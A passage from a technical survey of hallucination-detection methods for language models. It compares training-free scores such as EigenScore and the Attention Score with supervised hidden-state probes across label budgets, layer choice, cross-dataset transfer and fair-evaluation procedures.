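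| Mistral-7B, CoQA | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| Llama-2-7B, MS MARCO | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Llama-2-7B, CoQA | 0.90 | 0.96 |

The classifier gained 0.06 to 0.10. The appendix doesn't give the number of training labels, so it is unclear whether 100 would be enough. Bazarova and colleagues prefer TOHA because calculating *d* for every head takes a lot of compute.

### Learning curves for probes

Other studies vary the number of labels and find that some probes need few of them. *Thermodynamic Signatures of Reasoning* (2026) trains a probe on statistics inspired by physics and tests it on 1,000 examples from HaluEval. Its AUROC was 0.84 with 100 labels and 0.86 with the full training set. With 500 labels, it was within 0.006 of the full-set result.

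*Role-Break in Attention Heads* (2026) reports a similar curve for LLaVA-1.5-7B answering questions about pictures. The detector's AUROC was 0.936 with 50 faithful and 50 hallucinated tokens, 0.956 with 500 of each, and about 0.969 with the full training set. These detectors use features designed for the task, which probably helps them learn from few examples. A plain probe on a hidden state has thousands of weights to fit and may need more examples.

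*Shaking to Reveal* (2025) includes a linear probe as a baseline on TruthfulQA, with 100 to 500 labeled question-answer pairs. All the methods generally improved with more labels. The paper's own method, which gives the model a tailored extra prompt for each answer, had an AUROC of 0.734 with 100 labels and beat the linear probe for most label counts.

Shamsi (2026), in *Density Ridge Selective Prediction for LLM and VLM Hallucination Detection*, is more pessimistic and writes that supervised probes "degrade sharply when calibration labels are scarce". In experiments on 200 questions with five generated answers each, the proposed score beats its competitors by 0.05 to 0.20 in AUROC. The competitors named in the abstract are semantic entropy, topological methods and log-probability, so that margin doesn't measure how much probes degrade with few labels.

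*Adaptive Transfer of Representational Signatures for LLM Reliability Detection* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest curve for probes on hidden states. Its baseline reduces the last token's hidden state to a few directions, found by comparing correct and hallucinated answers to the same question, and fits a logistic regression to them. The paper's method, AdaST, combines this probe with five others, each trained on a different question-answering dataset. It uses the new dataset's labels to learn weights for the six probes, which can't be negative and must add up to 1. The table shows the results for TriviaQA, averaged over five models.

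| Labeled questions | Labeled answers | Probe trained on TriviaQA only | AdaST |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 375 | 0.795 | 0.838 |
| 50 | 750 | 0.804 | 0.842 |
| 100 | 1,500 | 0.823 | 0.843 |
| Full training set | – | 0.860 | 0.861 |

Across all six datasets, the gain from the borrowed probes was 0.068 with 25 labeled questions (0.742 to 0.810) and 0.044 with 50 (0.773 to 0.817).

Tuning on 25 questions uses 375 labeled answers, because Li, Wu and colleagues write two paraphrases of each question and sample five answers to each of the three versions. A program grades the answers against reference answers, so the additional labels take little extra work where references exist. Grading all 375 answers by hand would be a lot of work.

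A set of 375 answers to 25 questions holds less information than answers to 375 different questions. In a separate test with 25 questions, using one version of each question instead of three reduced the labeled answers from 375 to 125 and the probe's AUROC from 0.728 to 0.696. TOHA's 100 labeled answers are therefore hard to compare with AdaST's 25 labeled questions.

### When does a probe overtake a tuned score?

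None of these studies varies the number of labels for both a tuned training-free score and a plain probe on the same data, so we don't know how many labels it takes for one to overtake the other. That number probably depends heavily on the score.

For TOHA, the crossing point is above 100 labels on at least three of the five datasets, if the probe in that comparison was reasonable. For the Attention Score on FAVA-Annotation, it is probably above 222 labels.

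For weaker methods, it comes much earlier. With 25 labeled questions, the plain probe of Li, Wu and colleagues had an AUROC of 0.742, averaged over five models and six datasets, compared with 0.596 for HaloScope and 0.766 for SinkProbe, a probe on attention patterns. HaloScope isn't strictly a training-free score, but Hussain and Kantarcioglu's benchmark did include such scores. On HaluBench, a set of 500 graded answers, they trained on 400 and tested on 100. The best earlier probe reached 0.911, and every label-free method was near chance. On RAGTruth, 400 labels didn't help, since all 22 methods, supervised or not, scored between 0.43 and 0.57.

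By a rough estimate, a few hundred labels would probably be enough for a probe to beat EigenScore at its default layer. When Wang and colleagues cut answers after the first sentence, their probes with 9,000 labels beat EigenScore by 0.10 on Llama and 0.13 on Mistral. On TriviaQA, the plain probe of Li, Wu and colleagues was 0.065 below its best result when it had 375 labeled answers. If Wang and colleagues' probes lost as much, they would still lead by about 0.03 and 0.06. Using the labels to pick a better layer for EigenScore could let it match the probe on Llama, but on Mistral the new layer would have to add more than 0.06.

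Choosing a layer for a probe also takes no extra labels, because with cross-validation of the kind Lee and colleagues used, the same labels can be used to choose the layers and fit the weights. With only 100 labels, though, the ranking of layers would be as noisy for a probe as for a score.

### Labels from other datasets

A user can avoid labeling anything on a new task by using labels from older tasks to choose the layer, as Li, Wu and colleagues do for AdaST. Those labels still belong in any account of how a method works.

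1. Set aside one dataset as the new task and use the other five as sources.
2. Split each source's questions into 70% for fitting and 30% for validation.
3. At every candidate layer, find the direction from the average hallucinated hidden state to the average correct one on the fitting part, and compute its AUROC on the validation part.
4. Average the AUROC over the five sources and keep the layer with the highest average.

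The layer then stays fixed for every label budget on the new task. Li, Wu and colleagues don't report how much better a layer chosen on the new task would have been. The difference is probably small if the new task resembles the sources, since probe performance tends to vary little across layers.

TOHA's heads also transfer reasonably well. Bazarova and colleagues chose heads for Mistral-7B on one dataset and tested them on the others. On the two summarization sets, the results were within the normal variation of TOHA with heads chosen on the same data. On the three question-answering sets, they describe the transferred version only as competitive. Their t-tests on the summarization results showed no significant loss, but five runs per setting are too few to detect a modest one.

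Training a whole probe on borrowed labels works much less well. In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) trained every probe on 1,800 examples and varied where the examples came from. The table gives the prediction rejection ratio (0 for random scores) for Llama-3.1-8B on three sets of short-answer questions.

| Source of the training labels | Probe at the middle layer | Probe at the last layer |
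|---|---|---|
| The test dataset itself | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| A mix of other datasets | 0.46 | 0.26 |
| One other dataset, same task | 0.26 | −0.12 |
| Several datasets, different task | 0.35 | −0.14 |
| One dataset, different task | 0.32 | 0.18 |

The probability the model assigned to its own answer had a ratio of 0.57 without any labels, which beat every borrowed probe in the table. On longer texts, this baseline was no better than chance, and the borrowed probes were barely better.

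Stacey and colleagues also found that most layers perform about equally well when the training and test data match, but that the early and final layers perform much worse than the middle ones when the labels come from different data. The choice of layer therefore matters most to users who have no labels of their own. In these tests, the middle layer was the safest choice, and finding it requires no labels.

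A layer index contains much less information from the old task than a probe's weights do, so labels from older datasets are probably better suited to tuning a training-free score than to training a probe. One could compute EigenScore or the Attention Score at every layer on a few older datasets, pick the layer with the best average performance across them, and use that layer on the new task. None of these studies tried this.

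Choosing the layer on older datasets would still take some work, because the best layer differs between models. A user with a new model would have to run it on those datasets, and if the model writes its own answers, a person or program has to grade them again. Datasets of finished passages, such as FAVA-Annotation, avoid the regrading because the text is the same for every model.

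## What must a fair comparison with supervised probes hold equal?

Someone with a few hundred labeled answers can use them to tune a training-free score or to train a probe. Published comparisons often don't help them choose, because one side usually gets more tuning than the other. Stacey and colleagues surveyed papers since 2024 that test how well probes carry over to new data. Of these, 46% left out a strong baseline that needs no labels, and 61% left out a strong probe.

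### Comparisons that favor the training-free score

On FAVA-Annotation, the Attention Score reached an AUROC of 0.723, and the better of the two classifiers that Sriramanan and colleagues trained reached 0.565. But the tuning was unequal. The score could use the best of 32 layers, chosen on the same passages used to test it, while the classifiers ran at only two layers and were tested on new passages.

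A fairer test would choose the score's layer using the 222 passages used to train the classifiers, then evaluate every method on the other 112. The Attention Score would probably still lead, by about 0.14. With only 112 test passages, that is about two standard errors, so its lead is less secure than it appears from the published figures.

The comparison with EigenScore is unequal in a different way. EigenScore needs several answers to each question, so GPT-3 wrote 20 more for each prompt. The score reflects how much GPT-3's answers vary and doesn't use the passage that people had checked for errors. Even so, EigenScore's AUROC was 0.590, slightly above the Hidden Score's at its best layer.

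HaloScope, which trains a classifier on guessed labels, has an AUROC of 0.786 on TruthfulQA with LLaMA-2-7B, and a classifier trained on real labels has 0.810. But HaloScope's score also depends on real labels, because 100 labeled questions were used to choose its settings. A classifier trained on those same 100 labels would be a better comparison. The test also had only about 204 questions, so the standard error of each AUROC is about 0.03, which is larger than the 0.024 gap between them. In the same paper, EigenScore had an AUROC of 0.519 with its default settings.

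### Comparisons that favor the probe

The probe can also be the method that gets extra tuning. Inference-Time Intervention narrowly beat EigenScore on TruthfulQA, but Chen and colleagues noted that its accuracy was the best it reached on the validation set.

Lee and colleagues write that probing "drastically outperforms training-free methods", with AUROCs above 0.95 against 0.50 to 0.66. Their single-layer probe reaches 0.952 at the oracle layer, but their results table gives no layer for EigenScore or LLM-Check. To check that the comparison among probes was fair, they gave a rival last-layer probe the same strong penalty on large weights that their own method uses. On instruction-tuned models, this raised the rival's AUROC from 0.889 to 0.921, closing almost half of the gap to their own method, at 0.960. They made no similar adjustment to the training-free scores. A better layer would hardly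 close a gap of almost 0.4, but the size of the gap also reflects the paired texts in this test, which don't suit EigenScore.

Binkowski and colleagues compare the Attention Score with their own probe, a logistic regression on statistics of the attention maps. Their main table uses the score combined across all layers, and an appendix adds results for the best single layer. They kept 80% of each dataset for training and 20% for testing. The Attention Score has nothing to train, so its AUROC on the training answers is a second measurement on four times as many answers. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B, assuming that both best-layer figures come from the same layer. Layers are numbered from 0.

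| Dataset | All layers, test answers | Best layer, test answers | Same layer, training answers | Best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | 0.493 | 0.525 | 0.514 | 29 |
| HaluEval | 0.589 | 0.642 | 0.640 | 10 |
| Natural Questions | 0.556 | 0.607 | 0.607 | 0 |
| SQuAD | 0.538 | 0.572 | 0.558 | 0 |
| TriviaQA | 0.532 | 0.602 | 0.578 | 0 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.541 | 0.629 | 0.533 | 23 |

The best layer beats the all-layer version by 0.055 on average on the test answers, but the same layers beat it by only 0.021 on the training answers. Half of the difference comes from TruthfulQA, which has about 163 test answers and where the chosen layer's AUROC drops from 0.629 on the test answers to 0.533 on the training answers. The published table therefore shows selection inflation, which is largest on the smallest test set, as expected.

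The all-layer version therefore slightly understates the Attention Score's performance, but the conclusion doesn't change. The probe's AUROC on TriviaQA is 0.889, which is 0.29 higher than the Attention Score's at its best layer and 0.36 higher than the Attention Score's over all layers.

The same paper shows how much of such a lead comes from labels. Every row below uses the log-determinants of Llama-3.1-8B's attention maps on TriviaQA.

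| What happens to the log-determinants | What the labels decide | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Combined with equal weight over all heads and layers | Nothing | 0.532 |
| Combined with equal weight over the heads of the best layer | The layer | 0.602 |
| Logistic regression on the heads of the best layer | The layer and the heads' weights | 0.754 |
| Logistic regression on the heads of all layers | The heads' weights | 0.842 |

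Fitting weights helps much more here than picking a layer. One likely reason is that some heads have higher log-determinants for hallucinations and others have lower ones. An equal-weight sum would then cancel much of the signal, while a regression can flip the signs. Binkowski and colleagues found that on TriviaQA, 80% of heads have log-determinants that differ significantly between hallucinated and correct answers, though their test counts differences in either direction.

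### Equal tuning in other fields

Unequal tuning has also been a problem in semi-supervised learning, where models train on a few labeled examples and many unlabeled ones. In *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms* (2018), Avital Oliver and colleagues gave every method the same network and 1,000 trials of automatic tuning, including the baseline that used only the labeled examples. The gap between that baseline and the semi-supervised methods was smaller than earlier papers had reported. They also pointed out that researchers often tuned on a validation set several times larger than the labeled training set. With a realistically small validation set, they could not reliably tell the methods apart. HaloScope tunes on 100 labeled validation examples, which raises a milder version of the same concern.

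Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz compared methods for training image classifiers that still work on a new kind of image, in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2021). Under equal conditions on seven datasets, no method beat ordinary training by more than about one percentage point. Part of their explanation was that papers had chosen settings in different ways, some by using images of the new kind, which were supposed to be unseen. They recommended that each method include a rule for choosing its settings, and that researchers clearly mark any result that depends on test data.

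*True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* (Perez, Kiela and Cho, 2021) examines language models that learn a task from a few examples in the prompt. Earlier work had often used many extra labeled examples to choose the prompt. When only the few examples themselves were used to choose it, the resulting prompts were barely better than random ones and much worse than those chosen with extra labels. A training-free score whose layer was chosen using a large labeled set may similarly do worse for a user who has only a few labels.

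### Declaring settings and reporting a default

These findings suggest that researchers comparing a training-free score with a probe should list every free choice, how they made it and how many labels it took. For the Attention Score on FAVA-Annotation, Sriramanan and colleagues would report that they averaged over all heads and used both prompt and answer without consulting labels, but picked the layer using all 334 labeled passages. Such a list takes a few lines, and readers could see from it which figures a user without labels could hope to reproduce.

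A fair comparison should also report the score at a default setting chosen before any results are known, because a user without labels will get that score. The middle layer is an obvious default for EigenScore. The Attention Score has no obvious default, and its best layer in the first table ranges from 0 to 29 within one model. Combining all layers is a reasonable choice for it, since that doesn't require picking one.

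A paper should report the result at the default layer with a plot of the AUROC of both the score and the probe at every layer, marking the oracle layer as a ceiling. The plot shows whether the default is on a broad plateau or whether the best result comes from one isolated layer. If the score is near chance at a layer where the probe does well, the formula is missing information that the layer contains. If both do poorly at a layer, the layer is probably the problem.

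### Nested cross-validation in LayerMix

Reporting only defaults would be unfair to a score that gains a lot from a few labels, so researchers need a way to tune on labels without letting the test answers influence the result. Lee and colleagues propose LayerMix, which uses nested cross-validation to find the five best layers and averages their probes. They apply it to a 32-layer model and TruthfulQA data with 4,135 examples.

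1. Split the examples into five outer folds of 827. Set one aside for testing.
2. Split the remaining 3,308 into five inner folds. At each layer, train a probe on four of them and compute its AUROC on the fifth. Do this five times, so that each inner fold serves once for checking, and average the five AUROCs.
3. Keep the five layers with the highest averages.
4. Train a new probe at each of these layers on all 3,308 examples. The detector's output is the average of the five probabilities.
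5. Compute the detector's AUROC on the 827 test examples.
6. Repeat everything with each of the other outer folds as the test fold, and average the five results.

This takes 165 probes per outer fold, or 825 in all, but each one is a small regression. Lee and colleagues report that comparing all the layers on 5,000 examples takes about 30 seconds and the final probes take 5 seconds. For Qwen2.5-7B on TruthfulQA, the procedure picked layers 17 to 21 and reached an AUROC of 0.944, compared with 0.943 at the oracle layer. Across 25 models and three datasets, LayerMix matched or beat the oracle layer in 72 of 75 cases without using test labels to choose layers.

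Two details could still leak test information into the comparison. First, Lee and colleagues set the strength of the penalty on large weights to one value for all datasets, and they support it with a comparison on Qwen2.5-7B using the same three datasets. The value was therefore fixed after trials on the same benchmarks, and the inner folds don't cover that choice. Second, TruthfulQA has 817 questions, so the 4,135 examples include about five per question. The paper describes stratified folds, which keep the proportion of hallucinated examples equal but don't keep the examples for one question together. If a question appears in both the training and test folds, a probe can benefit from having seen it but a fixed formula can't, so folds for this kind of comparison should be split by question.

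The procedure is simpler for a training-free score, which has no weights to fit and so needs no inner folds. With the 167 pairs in FAVA-Annotation, a researcher could hold out about 33 pairs, compute the Attention Score's AUROC at every layer on the other 134, and apply the best layer to the held-out pairs. If the score's direction is also undecided, the researcher would choose it on the 134 pairs too. After five rounds, the average of the five held-out AUROCs estimates how well the whole procedure works, including the choice of layer.

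Different rounds may pick different layers, and scores from different layers can have very different scales, so the researcher should average the five AUROCs rather than rank all 334 scores in one list. To get one layer for use in practice, they can run the selection once more on all the labels.

### The same labels, layers and tokens

If 100 labels are used to choose the score's layer, the probe should get the same 100 to fit its weights and choose its layer and penalty. Otherwise a better result may only show that one method had more labels. Both methods should also have the same layers and token positions to choose from, because a method that can use the exact answer tokens has an advantage over one limited to the last generated token.

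A fair comparison needs labels from the same grader as well as equal numbers of labels. Stacey and colleagues labeled Llama-3.1-8B's long answers to biomedical questions twice, once with AlignScore, a smaller model that rates how well an answer agrees with a reference, and once with GPT-5 as the judge. They trained a middle-layer probe on each set of labels and tested each probe on both sets. The table gives the prediction rejection ratio (0 for random scores).

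| Training labels | Tested on AlignScore labels | Tested on GPT-5 labels |
|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| GPT-5 | −0.08 | 0.69 |

The probe that performs best under GPT-5's labels is worse than random under AlignScore's. A probe learns to match its grader's labels, including their quirks, so testing it with the same grader inflates its results, an advantage a fixed score doesn't have. A fair comparison on long answers should therefore include results under at least one grader that was not used in training. The choice of grader mattered much less on short answers.

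Belikova and Rykov (2026) argue in *Mycelium* that a reported score describes both the detector and the benchmark. Two scores are directly comparable only if their benchmarks closely agree on what counts as a hallucination, the unit they label, the metric and the kind of answers they contain. In one of the paper's examples, the same prediction scores anywhere from 0.27 to 1.00 depending on whether the annotation marks characters, words, entities or sentences. A probe's AUROC on labeled tokens in one paper therefore can't serve as the baseline for an answer-level score in another.

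### Labels for thresholds and direction

Setting a threshold also requires labels, and some metrics make it hard to see how much the threshold matters. Half of the passages in FAVA-Annotation contain hallucinations, so a detector that flags everything has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 of 0.667. For Llama-2-7B, Sriramanan and colleagues report an F1 of 0.683 for perplexity and 0.693 for the Attention Score. Both are barely better than flagging everything, and the two are nearly equal, although their AUROCs are 0.532 and 0.723. Researchers who report F1 or accuracy should say which labels they used to set the threshold, use the same number of labels to set the probe's threshold, and include the result for flagging everything.

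Finding a score's direction takes fewer labels, though a weak score needs more than one might expect. If the true AUROC is 0.6, then 20 labels, half of them hallucinations, give the right direction about 78% of the time, and 100 labels do so about 96% of the time. Papers also treat direction differently. Sriramanan and colleagues recommend trying both signs for scores based on output probabilities. Lee and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.445 for perplexity on HaluEval, so they evidently kept its direction fixed. Comparisons of perplexity across the two papers therefore also reflect this difference.

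Lee and colleagues also computed an AUROC using only the number of words in each answer, a check that every comparison of this kind should include. This baseline scored 0.546 on TruthfulQA, 0.610 on HaluEval and 0.511 on FaithDial. Their probes score far higher, but EigenScore (0.559, 0.594 and 0.542) is about level with the baseline and falls below it on HaluEval.

This check would also help explain why the Attention Score works best at layer 0 on three of Binkowski and colleagues' six datasets. At layer 0, attention weights depend only on the tokens and their positions, because no earlier layer has processed the text. In a longer text, each token has more tokens to attend to, which tends to lower its weight on itself. The score at that layer may therefore partly measure length.

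### Error bars that include the choice of settings

The bootstrap is a common way to put an error bar on an AUROC. It draws a random sample from the test answers, as large as the original set and with repeats allowed, computes the AUROC, and repeats this perhaps 1,000 times. The spread of the results estimates how much the AUROC would vary with a different test set.

If a researcher picks the best layer first and then runs the bootstrap at that layer, the error bar is centered on an AUROC that the selection has already inflated. It can exclude 0.5 even when the score is useless. To avoid this, the researcher should pick the layer again in every round, using only the answers drawn, and compute the AUROC on the answers left out. On average, a round leaves out about 37% of them, or 123 of the 334 FAVA-Annotation passages. The probe should go through the same rounds, with its layer and weights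 chosen again each time. The researcher can then compute the difference between the two detectors' AUROCs in each round, which varies less than either AUROC because an unusually hard sample affects both.

Pairs of passages, or all the answers to one question, should enter or leave a sample together. Copies of the same answer should also stay in the same inner fold. Otherwise, the probe trains on an answer that is also used to validate it, and its layer scores come out too high.

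Probe results can also vary between runs, unlike fixed scores, because many kinds of training start from random weights. Stacey and colleagues trained a last-layer probe on summarization data and tested it on science questions. One run gave a ratio of −0.33, while the average of five runs was −0.02. The standard deviation was 0.18, compared with only 0.03 on the dataset the probe trained on. Comparing against a single run could have made the fixed score look much better than it was.

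### Freezing the settings and testing on other data

Even careful cross-validation only shows how a detector performs on more data of the same kind. On a new task, a detector will use settings and weights chosen elsewhere, so a comparison should also fix both on one dataset or model and test on another. If the models differ in depth, researchers also have to state how they convert the chosen layer from one to the other, for instance as a fraction of the depth.

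Binkowski and colleagues found that a probe trained on a different dataset usually outperformed a fixed score, even though peculiarities learned from its training data might have put it at a disadvantage. They trained their attention-map probe on each of six question-answering datasets and tested it on the other five, using Llama-3.1-8B. The probe did better than the all-layer Attention Score in 27 of the 30 combinations. It also did better in 22 combinations, and tied in one, when the Attention Score used the layer where it did best on the test data. All of the probe's losses in both comparisons involved TruthfulQA, by far the smallest dataset, as the source or the target. However, the six datasets are fairly similar, and the Attention Score was weak on all of them.

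Lee and colleagues found that probes lost more performance when moved between datasets. The directions from correct to hallucinated texts were nearly unrelated between datasets, with an average cosine of 0.12, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle. The cosine between two halves of TruthfulQA, split by topic, was 0.85. For Mistral-7B, probes trained on one dataset and adapted with 500 labeled examples from another had an average AUROC of 0.703, compared with 0.931 for probes trained on the target dataset. On HaluEval, the adapted probes had AUROCs of 0.746 and 0.742. Asking models how likely their answers were to be true gave an average AUROC of 0.812 on HaluEval across three models and needed no labels.

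Stacey and colleagues ran the broadest test, training over 2,000 probes. The probability that Llama-3.1-8B assigned to its own short answers beat their standard hidden-state probes whenever the probes' training labels came from other data. The result was even clearer for Gemma-2-9B. The table gives the prediction rejection ratio, averaged over three sets of short-answer questions.

| Source of the probe's training labels | Probe, middle layer | Probe, last layer | Answer probability |
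|---|---|---|---|
| The test dataset itself | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| A mix of other datasets | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.64 |
| One other dataset, same task | 0.11 | −0.03 | 0.64 |
| Several datasets, different task | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.64 |
| One dataset, different task | 0.21 | 0.08 | 0.64 |

For Gemma, the answer probability beat these probes even when they were trained on the test dataset's labels. A probe that reads attention maps and token probabilities did slightly better there, scoring 0.66, but scored 0.34 or less on the other rows.

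This is good evidence that a fixed score can hold up better than a probe on new data. But the answer probability has no layer, head or token to choose. All nine label-free methods in the study use output probabilities or several sampled answers, and none applies a formula to hidden states or attention maps. EigenScore or the Attention Score would also have to carry over a layer and a direction chosen elsewhere, so they may not have the same advantage over a probe.

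The choice of tokens can also matter little when a probe's training and test data match, but much more when they come from different tasks. Averaged over Llama and Gemma, a probe that used the mean over all answer tokens had a ratio of 0.58 on matching data, and one that used the last token had 0.57. When the training data came from a different task, the ratios fell to 0.25 and 0.09, respectively.

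On long answers, where neither kind of detector worked on new data, the answer probability had a ratio of −0.01 for Llama and −0.10 for Gemma. The middle-layer probe's ratio was 0.32 for both models with matching training data and at most 0.12 otherwise. These figures use AlignScore labels, and the middle-layer probe on Llama did somewhat better with GPT-5 as the judge.

For short answers, a detector can combine a supervised probe with the answer's probability. Stacey and colleagues measure how far an answer's hidden state lies from the probe's training data and rank that distance among the training examples, from 0 for the closest to 1 for the farthest. The answer probability gets a weight of 0.5 plus this rank, capped at 1, and the probe gets the rest. For a rank of 0.2, for example, the weights are 0.7 for the answer probability and 0.3 for the probe.

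For Llama, the combination had a ratio of 0.66 with matching training data, higher than either ingredient alone. On other data, it never fell below the answer probability's ratio of 0.57. Stacey and colleagues used SciQ, a set of science questions, to choose between two versions of the weighting, although SciQ is also one of the three short-answer test sets. They disclose this and also report the results without SciQ.
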